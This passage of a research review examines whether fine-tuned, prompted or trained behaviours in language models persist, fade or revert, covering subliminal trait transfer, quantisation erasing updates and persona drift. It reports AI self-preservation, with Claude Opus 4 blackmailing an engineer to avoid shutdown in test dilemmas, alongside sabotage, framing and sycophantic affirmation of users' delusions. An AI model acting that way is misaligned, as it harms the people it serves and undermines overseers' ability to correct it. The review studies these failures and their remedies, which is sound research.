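Comparing behaviour and activations on the same prompts shows more directly how they diverge. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, did this with a preference for owls. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, on 90 examples that favoured owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything except digits and punctuation and used the rest to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original assistant. That copy produced the numbers for the next one, and so on for ten generations. A model can pick up a preference from such data even though the data contains no words about it, an effect called subliminal learning.

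The researchers ran three such lines. In each generation, they asked the model 20 questions that invited it to choose an animal and counted the answers that mentioned owls. They also measured how far the model's activations had moved from the original assistant's, along a direction taken from the owl-trained models that started the other two lines.

| Measure | First owl-trained model | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
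|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention owls | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Probe reading, as a share of the first model's | 100% | about 75% | 57.5% |

After the first step, the share of owl answers fell by more than half, while the probe reading fell by less than a quarter. The original assistant never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Two of the three lines were chosen partly because their number data passed the filter well, so the rates may not hold for other lines.

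Each generation began as a fresh copy, so the trait was passed from model to model and weakened, rather than surviving further training inside one model. The study is relevant here because its two measures disagree. They disagreed completely when the researchers replaced Qwen's usual system prompt with an empty one. The tenth-generation models then mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, while the probe reading stayed positive on every question. The first owl-trained models still mentioned owls in at least 75% of their answers with the same empty prompt, so the prompt did not make the behaviour impossible.

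### A trace need not affect behaviour

The internal difference does not show that the owl preference was still at work, but hidden, under the empty prompt. To test whether this difference could produce the behaviour, Vo and colleagues took the average shift in activations between a tenth-generation model and the original assistant and added it to the original assistant's activations. With the empty prompt, the original assistant then mentioned owls in 19% of its answers. But the added shift was about 93% as large as the activations themselves at that layer. This shows that a strong push in this direction can produce owl answers, although the much smaller shift already present in the tenth-generation models produced none.

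A positive probe reading alone does not show that the trait is present. In a fourth line, so few of the first model's outputs passed the filter that the preference never took hold. Under the usual prompt, that line's later generations still gave probe readings of 15 to 18% of the first model's value. When the researchers added the line's own shift to the original assistant at the same strengths, they got no owls. A direction made by subtracting one set of dolphin prompts from another also gave positive readings on the owl-trained lines, about as large as those from a direction meant to separate owls from dolphins.

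The effect of a trace can also depend on later training. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, studied the memory of the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. Common optimisers keep a running average of recent updates, so a batch of data can still influence training after it is gone. Xu trained copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B on numbers generated by either an owl-biased model or a neutral one, then moved only this running average from an owl copy to a neutral copy. The neutral copy's outputs stayed exactly the same, but once training continued on other data, its weights and activations began to diverge from what they would have been without the transfer.

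If a relearning test reuses the optimiser from earlier training, the model could appear to have retained information that was stored only in the optimiser. Zhou started every relearning run with a new optimiser, so the 18% saving must have come from the weights.

Xu then trained the model further with the complete stored difference, in both weights and optimiser, using three courses of training designed to produce contrasting results. The difference changed the model's preference for owls, measured in log-probability, by −0.658 in one course, +0.008 in another and +0.658 in the third. Results were also mixed with ordinary training data in random order. The earlier exposure to owl-biased numbers made owl answers more likely in 29 of 42 such runs and less likely in the other 13.

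## New kinds of prompt, compression and other changes without training

A model can stop showing an adapted behaviour even without further training. This can happen when it is given a kind of prompt that it never saw while learning the behaviour, or when someone alters its weights directly, usually to make it cheaper to run.

An unfamiliar prompt doesn't change a model's weights. If the company with the pirate model asks it for a spreadsheet formula and gets plain English, the pirate training probably never affected such requests. A model can lose a behaviour on a kind of prompt only if it once showed the behaviour on such prompts. To find out whether a behaviour was lost or never spread to unfamiliar prompts, a researcher has to test familiar and unfamiliar prompts straight after the adaptation, before anything disturbs the model.

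### A habit learned for mathematics

De la Fuente and Conmy produced a clear case in which a trained behaviour failed to spread to new kinds of prompt. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on mathematics questions with worked solutions that put the final answer in a box. They wanted it to box every answer, as a company might want an assistant always to identify itself. They then asked it for gift advice, facts and technical instructions. In other versions, they added the same sentence to every training answer.

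| Training answers, all on mathematics | Boxed answers to other questions |
|---|---|
| Worked solutions only | 10.3% |
| With a neutral sentence added | 62.5% |
| With a sentence stating the rule | 94.5% |
| With the rule, but no training on the box itself | 97.4% |

With the rule added, the model apparently learned to write the sentence and then follow it. Starting the model's answer with the sentence also made it more likely to use a box. This would explain why the model did just as well without being trained directly on the box. The habit still spread when the sentence appeared equally often in each of the first five positions, so the sentence didn't have to come first.

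The effect of the neutral sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", is harder to explain. The sentence has nothing to do with boxes, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation. Other filler sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%. Perhaps the model starts writing the familiar sentence in answer to any question, and the answer then resembles its training examples closely enough that it adds the box too. If so, the boxes should appear mainly in answers that contain the sentence.

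### Behaviours that ordinary prompts rarely bring out

A behaviour may also seem absent because the test gives the model few chances to show it. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested two automatic methods that compare two models' answers and describe the differences. One model was a version of Gemma-2-9B fine-tuned in an earlier study to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. On 1,000 prompts from real users, neither method found this assumption. Both instead reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes broke down.

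Kempf and colleagues found that only a few of the prompts called for an answer that would reveal the assumption, and that even on those the model revealed it rarely and inconsistently. Someone who tested the model only on prompts like these after a disturbance might conclude that the disturbance had removed the behaviour.

They also tested a Qwen model that had learned to give risky financial advice. Its tendency towards harmful advice was relevant to only 3.4% of the test comparisons. But its answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model, so the shorter answers, a side effect of the training, were much easier to see than the behaviour it was meant to produce.

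A change of setting can also weaken trained behaviour. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of publicly released models with trained-in personas such as sarcastic, poetic or loving. An automatic classifier guessed the persona from a model's text. The post gives the classifier's accuracy as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed personas and false guesses. On chat answers the classifier scored between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on the model family. When the same models worked as agents, calling tools and sending emails, it scored only 0.29 to 0.55 on the text of the emails. It scored near chance, about 0.09, on models without persona training, so some of the character carried over.

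The classifier was trained on chat answers and may be less accurate on emails, but this is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. In a follow-up, the models drafted the same emails without the tools and other agent instructions. Most of the gap came from the agent set-up and a smaller part from the email format.

### Safety training that did not reach agents

The most detailed study of this problem in a commercial model is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, Anthropic had tested models in invented dilemmas where an AI agent could gain something by misbehaving, and in up to 96% of runs Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* looked for the cause and tried several remedies, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and smaller models.

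They concluded that the safety training behind the Claude 4 models had a gap, because nearly all of it consisted of chat conversations without tools. They suspect that when the model was placed in an agent's situation, it was "reverting to its pretraining prior", treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acting as AIs often do in science fiction. But "reverting" is the wrong word if the safety training never affected these situations, because the model would simply have kept its earlier behaviour there.

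Some of their evidence supports the explanation. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if good conduct were tied to the trained character. When they trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs and left the later training unchanged, misconduct fell significantly. This shows that early training can affect an agent's conduct, but such stories might also help if the misconduct had another source. Checking whether the base model makes the same choices in the same scenarios would test the explanation more directly.

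Some remedies had wider effects than others. In tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. Kutasov and colleagues first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI had resisted the temptation to misbehave, which lowered the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

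But this training on scenarios close to the test did not improve results on a separate automated audit for misconduct in many other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never committed blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on scenarios like those in the test.

A very different dataset consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. A model trained on 3 million tokens of these conversations did as well on the original tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling those tests, and it did better on an older version of the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution more closely, the misconduct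 rate was 19%.

Training on documents about the constitution and stories about good AIs also helped, although none of them described the test scenarios. In one experiment, it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But models trained this way still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and so did Opus 4.5.

To test whether the gains would last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller model with different amounts and kinds of this early training, then put them all through the same RL. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that the versions that were better aligned before RL stayed ahead throughout it on the dilemmas, tests of adherence to the constitution and the automated audit.

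The RL was aimed at harmlessness, so it could have erased the lead by bringing the weaker versions up to the level of the stronger ones, but it did not. It also kept rewarding good conduct, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains would survive RL on unrelated tasks. OpenAI used RL on mathematics, code and reasoning in its midtraining study and found no lasting difference in agent tests between models trained on good and bad AI behaviour. The two studies also used different documents, so the later RL may not be the only reason their results differ.

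Seven months later, Anthropic still regarded the problem as unsolved. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Training does sometimes carry over to new kinds of prompt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents had not used and in multi-turn audits. The agents worked on several benchmarks for each problem at once, which may have favoured methods with a broad effect. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that variety helps. Conduct in their agent scenarios improved faster when they added tool descriptions to harmlessness exercises that did not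 need tools.

### How rounding can undo a small change

Compression does change the weights. The most common kind is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit copy of a model takes up roughly a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one. *Balancing Fidelity and Plasticity* (2025) gives the basic operation: if the format can store only multiples of a step Δ, a weight W becomes

stored weight = Δ × (the whole number nearest to W ÷ Δ)

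Many models use a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the available numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. Suppose a weight is 1.5 and fine-tuning adds 0.003. The new value, 1.503, is closer to 1.5 than to the next available number, 1.5078, so it is stored as 1.5 and the change disappears. A change of 0.005 would be rounded up to 0.0078. In a 4-bit format where the neighbours of 1.5 are 1 and 2, any change smaller than 0.25 would disappear.

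Fine-tuning often makes changes this small. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, used LoRA to make Nemotron-3.5, an Nvidia model with 120 billion weights, better at carrying out long programming tasks. Developers usually add the LoRA weights to the original ones before release. Half of the changes were smaller than 1.5% of a rounding step, and only 2.6% of all the changes reached the half step needed to alter the stored number.

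Rounding to BF16 left a change 34% as large as the one the model had learned. When Sandha and colleagues added the same learned change to Nvidia's compressed release, which mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, 7% was left, and none of the 4-bit weights changed. Rounding removed a larger share of smaller updates. Early in training, when the update was smallest, BF16 kept only 7% of it.

These percentages measure the size of the change in the weights, not how much of the behaviour is left. Sandha and colleagues therefore compared two fine-tuned BF16 models on a benchmark of programming tasks, where the original model scored 63.3 in their set-up. The first, made by adding an ordinary LoRA update to the original and rounding the result, scored 63.5, practically no improvement. The second was trained on the same data and schedule, but the researchers rounded the weights at every training step as they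 would be for release, so the training corrected for the rounding. It scored 69.1, even though rounding had removed the same share of its update.

The comparison does not give a score for the ordinary update before rounding, so it does not show directly how much improvement the rounding removed. Still, the mechanism is clear, and it is a more literal return to the default than anything in the retraining experiments. In the rounded model, more than 97% of the weights that LoRA was supposed to change were identical to the original's, whereas in the models that Glass and colleagues edited, the behaviour often disappeared while the edit stayed in the weights. The rounded model loads and runs without any error message, so a developer who tested only the unrounded version would not notice that the changes had been lost.

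Keeping the LoRA weights separate does not always avoid the problem. In a smaller model of the same family, rounding again caused the software running it to apply these weights at only 0.4 to 0.5 times their intended strength. In an earlier version of the large model, the software failed to apply the LoRA weights in 80 of 232 components, without warning.

*Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) reports a related effect in ternary models, whose main weights can take only three values. Exporting such a model in BF16 after gentle fine-tuning can reverse most of the changes fine-tuning made from one value to another. One known remedy is to round randomly to one of the two neighbouring BF16 values; the closer a value is, the more likely it is to be chosen. For example, 1.503 would become 1.5078 38% of the time and 1.5 otherwise, so small changes survive on average.

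Rounding could also bring back knowledge that a developer tried to remove. Developers usually make a model "unlearn" something by adjusting its weights slightly, and if the adjustments are too small for the storage format to represent, the knowledge returns when the model is stored. Sandha and colleagues mention unlearning as one of the areas where researchers have seen small updates vanish.

### Rounding errors of the same size, opposite results

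Compression also affects behaviour in ways other than rounding away the update. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer pandas using number sequences that never mentioned them, much as Vo and colleagues did with owls. They then compressed the models with several methods and asked for their favourite animal. They applied the same compression to control models, which were trained on number sequences from a model with no such preference.

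Compression to 8 bits changed little. At 4 bits, the result depended on the method.

| Version | Probability of "panda", trained models | Probability of "panda", controls | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 53.1% and 55.8% | 17.3% | 1 |
| 4-bit, HQQ method | 60.9% and 66.9% | 16.9% | 1.23 and 1.30 |
| 4-bit, NF4 method | 27.9% and 29.5% | 18.1% | 0.27 and 0.30 |

(The two values are for two training runs. The retained fraction uses the controls at each precision as the default.)

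The two compression methods made rounding errors of nearly the same total size, but NF4 removed about 70% of the preference, while the other method strengthened it. An experimenter who had tried only NF4 might have concluded that compression returns a model to its default.

Masud and Shefa then shuffled the HQQ method's errors among neighbouring weights, which amounts to making small random changes to the weights while keeping the size of each error fixed. If disturbing the weights generally pushed a model toward its default, the shuffled errors should have weakened the preference consistently, but the retained fraction ranged from 0.2 to 1.6, depending on the shuffle. Stronger compression caused general damage instead. At 3 bits even the original model gave worse answers, and at 2 bits it no longer produced words.

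Both 4-bit methods kept over 99% of the fine-tuning change, which seems to contradict the 93% loss that Sandha and colleagues measured. The results probably differ because the weights started at different points. Sandha and colleagues added an update to weights that were already exactly at values the format can represent, so a small change always rounded back to the original value. Masud and Shefa rounded 16-bit weights to 4 bits for the first time, so most of them started between two such values.

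Suppose a hundred weights are spread evenly between 1 and 1.5, the storage format allows only those two values, and each weight is increased by 0.005. About one weight crosses the midpoint and is stored as 1.5 instead of 1, so the average stored change is 0.005, as intended. If all hundred weights had started at exactly 1, none of the stored values would have changed. The 99% figure measures this average effect, counting only the part of the change in the original direction. It excludes the much larger errors in other directions, which can still alter the behaviour.

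How the model acquired the preference also mattered. Masud and Shefa trained other copies on text that openly praised pandas, stopping when the preference was about as strong as in the first group. At 4 bits, these models kept 0.98 to 1.04 times their original preference. Masud and Shefa attribute the difference to the first group having learned the preference in a hidden way. But open training reached 98% within 20 steps, so these models also had far less training than the first group. Comparing models with equal amounts of training would help to separate the two explanations. The study covers one model and one animal, so other behaviours may react differently.

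Standard benchmarks can miss changes of this kind. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), which compressed models in stages from 8 bits down to 2, found that a model's overall accuracy can stay the same while many of its individual answers change. This can happen when the compressed model loses as many correct answers as it gains.

### Removing weights and averaging models

Pruning removes weights or whole neurons to make a model smaller or faster. It can bring back an earlier behaviour if it removes the parts that hold the newer one. Jain and colleagues did this in their counting networks by deleting a few neurons, but they targeted those neurons and the networks were very simple. Pruning for compression usually removes weights that are small or contribute little to the output, whether they came from pretraining or later training, so it would probably cause some loss of the newer behaviour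 along with general damage to the model.

Merging here means averaging the weights of two or more models with the same structure. An equal average of an adapted model and its reference model halves every change that the adaptation made. The behaviour need not halve, because a model's output does not change in proportion to its weights. A refusal, for instance, might persist until the average contains mostly the reference model and then disappear quickly. Measuring the retained fraction at only one mixing ratio would miss this, so it makes sense to measure it at several. Averaging also makes the changes more likely to be lost in later rounding. The change of 0.005 in the earlier example was large enough to survive in BF16, but half of it, 0.0025, would be rounded away.

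## How prompted roles and instructions fade in long conversations

A role or instruction set by a prompt can stop working during a conversation, even though the prompt stays in the context window. The default here is the same model without the prompt. A fair comparison gives that model an equally long conversation, because length alone can change its answers.

### Drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. For example, one might be told to always reply in French and the other to be joyful. At each of eight rounds (one message from each side), the researchers replaced the latest user message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program then scored the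 answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, it checked whether the answer was in French. The 100 system prompts covered languages, characters, answer formats, memorised facts and multiple-choice responses.

In 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its prompt. GPT-3.5 followed its instructions better, but its score still fell by 10%. Both models are very old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. The drift also appeared when the chatbot on the other side of the conversation had no system prompt, so drift can happen without a competing instruction.

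The LLaMA model also began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, which it had never seen and could only infer from the messages. A French-speaking chatbot that turns joyful because its partner is joyful has picked up a new behaviour rather than returned to its default. The scores don't always show which of these has happened. If the chatbot starts answering in English, for example, it may have returned to its default language or copied its partner's.

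### A shrinking share of attention

Li and colleagues suspected that the prompt's influence fades because of attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. The network has many attention heads, small parts that work in parallel. For each new token, every head assigns a weight to each token so far, and these weights add up to 1. The prompt stays the same length as the conversation grows, so its share of the total weight can shrink.

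Suppose a system prompt has 100 tokens, each round of conversation adds 300, and an attention head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens. The prompt then receives 25% of the attention after one round, 4% after eight and 0.3% after a hundred.

In the LLaMA2-7B attention head that Li and colleagues examined, the prompt's share of attention stayed almost constant while this smaller model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next one. Simple dilution does not match this pattern. If attention were spread evenly across tokens, a 400-token reply that began after the first round would have halved the prompt's share, from 25% to 12.5%, by the time it ended.

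Li and colleagues explain this geometrically. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The tokens of a prompt point in similar directions, so together they fill only a narrow cone. Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified network, the tokens a model generates stay close to this cone. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that attention heads never move a token out of the cone. Text from the user can point in new directions and so widen the cone.

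The prompt's cone then makes up at most about ε^(d₂ − d₁) of the wider one, where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of dimensions before and after the user's text is added, and ε is how far a token can be from the cone. If ε is 0.1, three extra dimensions reduce the fraction to about a thousandth. This fraction measures volume, which is only indirectly related to the amount of attention. On this account, the prompt weakens almost entirely because of the user's text rather than the model's own replies.

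Li and colleagues then tried raising the system prompt's share of attention. Their method replaces the share π with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and reduces the attention on everything else to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. This made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its prompt better but somewhat lowered its accuracy on a test of general knowledge. For the same loss of accuracy, the method worked at least as well overall as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages.

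The method did better than repetition early in a conversation and worse later on. This fits poorly with the theory that fading attention to the prompt causes drift, because restoring attention should then help most in the late rounds, when the prompt has lost the most. More attention to an instruction may simply improve obedience at any point. Li and colleagues present the link as a hypothesis, since they observed only that attention loss and drift occur together.

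### A hundred rounds in character

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence that models revert to their default behaviour during a conversation, in *Persistent Personas?*. They fixed the user's messages in advance, so the model had no second chatbot to imitate. They tested two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron (4 to 49 billion weights), as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*.

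The conversations lasted 102 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a collection of real chats. In one kind, the user interviewed the character about its childhood, values and favourite books. In the other, the user asked for recipes, travel plans and facts, using questions that real people had put to chatbots. The researchers also ran both kinds of conversation with the same models without a role. They cut each conversation at ten points, from no history to the full length, and asked the same sets of test questions after each cut. All the conversations fitted within the models' context windows.

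A separate model rated each reply for the character's knowledge, its style and whether it stayed in role. In the task conversations, these ratings were significantly lower from round 7 onward than at the start. In the interviews, they were significantly lower only in the final rounds.

Falling ratings alone could mean reversion, drift or damage, but two further measures point to reversion. As conversations grew longer, personality interviews after each cut showed the role-playing models' traits moving away from those of their characters and closer to those of the same model without a role. The researchers also searched the answers for word patterns that distinguished a model playing a character from the same model without a role. For instance, Gemini playing Gaston said "Magnificent", while Gemini without a role described itself as an AI. The character's patterns became rarer over the conversation,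 and those of the model without a role became more common. By the last round, there were 41.27% fewer distinguishing patterns than at the start (95% confidence interval 36.50 to 45.73%). The reversion was therefore substantial but incomplete, though the count is only a rough guide to its size because some patterns matter more to a character than others.

Instruction following and safety also changed, in ways that depended partly on the subject of the conversation.

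| Measure | Interviews about the role | Everyday tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the role in the conversation | Clearly lower only in the last rounds | Clearly lower from round 7 |
| Answers to test questions about the role | Worse | Worse |
| Quality of answers to general instructions | Rose to the level of the model without a role | Rose, then declined |
| Refusals of harmful requests | Rose | Rose |
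| Refusals of harmless requests | Rose | Fell |

At first, the role-playing models complied with harmful requests more often than the same models without a role. When asked how to hurt someone, Gemma, playing Lestat, initially answered in character, but after 102 rounds of interview it refused outright. Losing the role made the model safer. The same loss would be unwelcome in a tutor that has to ask questions instead of giving answers, and a tutor's conversations are mostly about tasks.

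Some of the changes in the table are not a return to default behaviour. The late decline in general answers during task conversations also affected the models without a role, so it looks like an effect of the long history itself. The role-playing models already refused more harmless requests than the others at the start, so the further rise during interviews was not a simple return to the default.

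The ratings of general answers are the least reliable of these results. One of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with the judging model barely more than chance would predict (a Cohen's κ of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), partly because two answers were often equally good. Agreement on refusals was much higher, with a κ of 0.96. On IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions and can be scored by a program, role-playing models were usually less accurate than models without a role, but their accuracy mostly did not change significantly over the conversation.

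Roles probably do last longer in conversations about the role than in task conversations, but the ratings may exaggerate the difference. A model playing the vampire Lestat has fewer chances to sound like him when asked for a shortbread recipe than when asked about Lestat's childhood. On identical test questions about the role, the decline did not differ significantly between the two kinds of conversation. In the personality interview, however, which also used identical questions, models were closer to their defaults after task conversations.

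This difference remained when the conversations had the same number of tokens, so length alone cannot explain it. Larger models lost less of the role, but even the largest lost a significant amount.

### Reminders help, but only for a while

If a role fades because the prompt is now far back in the conversation, repeating the prompt should restore it. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, all four models rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54.

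The researchers varied the reminder's content and timing. It was either the full role description, a two-sentence request to remember the role, or a new instruction written by another model, which was given information on which symptoms had become too weak or too strong. Fixed reminders came three times, while the others came only when the score had moved at least about 4.3 points from its first value.

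| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short request | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short request | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full role description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full role description | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Targeted instruction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

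The last column covers only the period in which reminders could have an effect, but much of the loss came earlier. Without reminders, the score fell by about eight points between the first and second ratings, when the conversation was only eight messages long. That is very early for later messages to have crowded out the prompt. The students may have mentioned many symptoms in their opening messages because the prompt asked them to talk about their symptoms, and later had less reason to mention them.

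Sending reminders only after the model drifted worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule. It didn't save messages either, because models usually drifted far enough to trigger four or five of the reminders with fixed wording. The full description worked modestly better than the short request, but the difference was not significant when Leins and colleagues analysed strong and moderate symptoms separately.

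The targeted instruction worked much better, but its advantage is hard to interpret. The other model wrote it using the same 18 symptoms that determined the score, so it may have taught the student to do well on the test rather than to play the role well. It also included information about the recent conversation that the other reminders lacked. A fairer comparison would give the targeted instruction on a fixed schedule and score it on a different measure.

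Part of any reminder's effect may be unrelated to its content. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that in long programming sessions, a reminder of the model's identity, with an example of the required format, raised compliance with other strict formats by 8.1 percentage points. A message with the same structure but no mention of identity raised compliance just as much. Leins and colleagues did not test a comparable control message.

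The study did not test how the models would have talked without the role, so it measured drift from the role rather than a return to default behaviour. An ordinary assistant would be expected to get a low symptom score, but so could a model still speaking as a student who has become cheerful and well organised.

### When the questionnaire and the conversation disagree

A model can also look stable on one measure and unstable on another. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work by members of their group in which models stayed in role when asked directly about themselves, but the role faded from their spontaneous talk. Asking about the role may bring it back, so a questionnaire could partly restore the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

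*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) compared role-playing models' self-reports with observers' ratings of their conversation and found that agreement between the two varied by model. Over nine exchanges on neutral topics, four of five models reported increasingly severe symptoms on a standard questionnaire. Observer ratings fell for GPT-5.4 over the same exchanges, while both measures rose for Gemini and DeepSeek.

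GPT-5.4's simulated patients were getting worse according to the questionnaire but better according to the observer ratings. Neither trend by itself shows that the model was returning to its default, because the models' own questionnaire scores without a role ranged over nearly the whole scale. A rise in score could therefore move one model toward its default and another away from it.

### Continuing its own earlier turns

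Attention decay is one explanation for fading roles. Another is that a model continues the pattern of its own earlier turns. Pretraining teaches it to continue documents consistently, so several recent plain answers from the assistant make another more likely, regardless of the prompt at the top.

Suppose that a system prompt makes pirate speech 20 times as likely as plain speech, and that each earlier reply in plain English halves those odds. After three plain replies, the odds are 2.5 to 1, so the chance of pirate speech is 71%. After five, it is 38%. Earlier replies in pirate speech would raise the odds. If replies affect the odds this way, a role could last for a long time and then disappear quickly after a few lapses. Requests for recipes would weaken the role faster than interviews because the answers contain less of the character for the model to continue.

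Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, proposed this explanation after experiments with simulated users with delusional beliefs. Models from the Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Qwen families tended to affirm the beliefs during a conversation. Luthra tried telling the model at the fourth turn to be honest, telling it that its replies had made the user more confident, and asking it to assess its own conduct. Each made the model push back openly, but it went back to affirming the beliefs within a few turns, once the user returned to the subject.

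The models criticised the claims correctly when given them outside the conversation, so they could recognise the flaws. Stating that the user held a senior position had no clear effect, and neither did removing the emotional content. The experiments were small and most used a single model, so these null results in particular may not replicate. Luthra did not test the explanation that the model was continuing its earlier agreement.

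In the title, "revert" means a return to the pattern from earlier in the conversation, not to the unprompted default. The model criticises a claim given on its own, so criticism is closer to its default. The conversation moved the model away from that default, and the request for honesty brought it back only briefly. In *Persistent Personas?*, by contrast, the conversation moved the model toward its default. Both results make sense if models do continue the pattern of their own earlier turns, because the direction then depends on what those turns contain.

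The news site Slashdot describes a study of five models in which those that scored higher on safety became more cautious as conversations with a seemingly delusional user went on. This also fits the account that early caution makes later caution more likely, but the models might equally have become more cautious because the user's statements gave them more evidence of a problem.

A simpler possibility is that a model mostly responds to the latest message. Luthra's models went back to affirming the beliefs when the user brought them up again, so returning to the subject may have been enough to cause the change. According to the trade publication PPC Land, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that the most recent user message strongly predicted how close a reply was to the model's usual assistant character, but only weakly predicted the change from the previous reply. That study concerns the character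 a model has without a prompted role, so the result may not apply to prompted roles and instructions.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The reminder study contains some evidence against the idea that a model mainly continues its own turns. The researchers removed each reminder after the student's next reply but left the reply in the conversation. If models mostly continued their own turns, a reply that was back in character should have helped the role to last. With the fixed schedule, however, scores held roughly steady between ratings when a reminder came in between (changes of −0.55 for the short request and +0.82 for the full description) and fell by about five points when none did. The difference is somewhat inflated because the intervals without a reminder include the steep early fall. Even so, one in-character reply evidently did little to sustain the role.

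The same study is also hard to reconcile with a simple attention-decay explanation. The targeted instruction added only two to four sentences, much less text about the role than the full description, yet it worked far better. The model's next task apparently mattered more than how much of the prompt it had just read.

A cleaner test would replace the model's earlier replies while leaving the prompt, the user's messages and the total length unchanged. This would be easy with the method of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, which already produces each conversation with and without the role. One could give a model the Gaston prompt, then fifty rounds with replies from the version without a role, and then the usual test questions. If the role fades because the model imitates its earlier replies, the model should drop the role almost at once. If the role fades only because the prompt gets a smaller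 share of attention, replacing the replies should make little difference.

The opposite test would delete the prompt but keep fifty rounds of in-character replies. If new replies still sounded like Gaston, the model would be relying on the transcript, and a prompt at the top would matter less to a role in progress than it seems to.

Lengthening only one side of the conversation would test Li and colleagues' geometric account. If the account is right, adding unrelated text to the user's messages should weaken the role, while adding the same number of tokens to the model's replies, in the same style as before, should hardly affect it. If simple dilution is the cause, both additions should weaken the role equally.

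In Luthra's experiments, the equivalent change would be to rewrite the model's early agreement as polite disagreement and leave the user's messages unchanged. If the model then kept disagreeing, its own earlier replies would be the likely cause of the relapse. If it began to agree as soon as the user pressed the point, the user's latest message would be a better explanation. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń, 2026) uses a related method on a smaller scale. It examines counterfactual versions of a model's reasoning to look for individual sentences that commit the model to agreeing with the user. Applied to whole conversations, the same approach could show whether a role fades gradually or depends on a few particular replies.

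## How the trained assistant character shifts in long contexts

When a prompted role fades in a long conversation, the model tends to fall back to its trained assistant character. But post-training added that character to a base model, so it might fade in a long context too. The model might then behave more like its base model, or in a way that resembles neither the base model nor the usual assistant. To tell which has happened, researchers have to give the base model the same context and compare. They have rarely done this, so their results are better evidence of how much a model departs from its usual character than of what it changes into.

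### Finding the assistant among 275 characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for the assistant character in the activations of three post-trained models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, including a consultant, an editor, a ghost and a bard. Each character had five system prompts, and under each prompt the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. A judging model filtered out answers that did not express the character.

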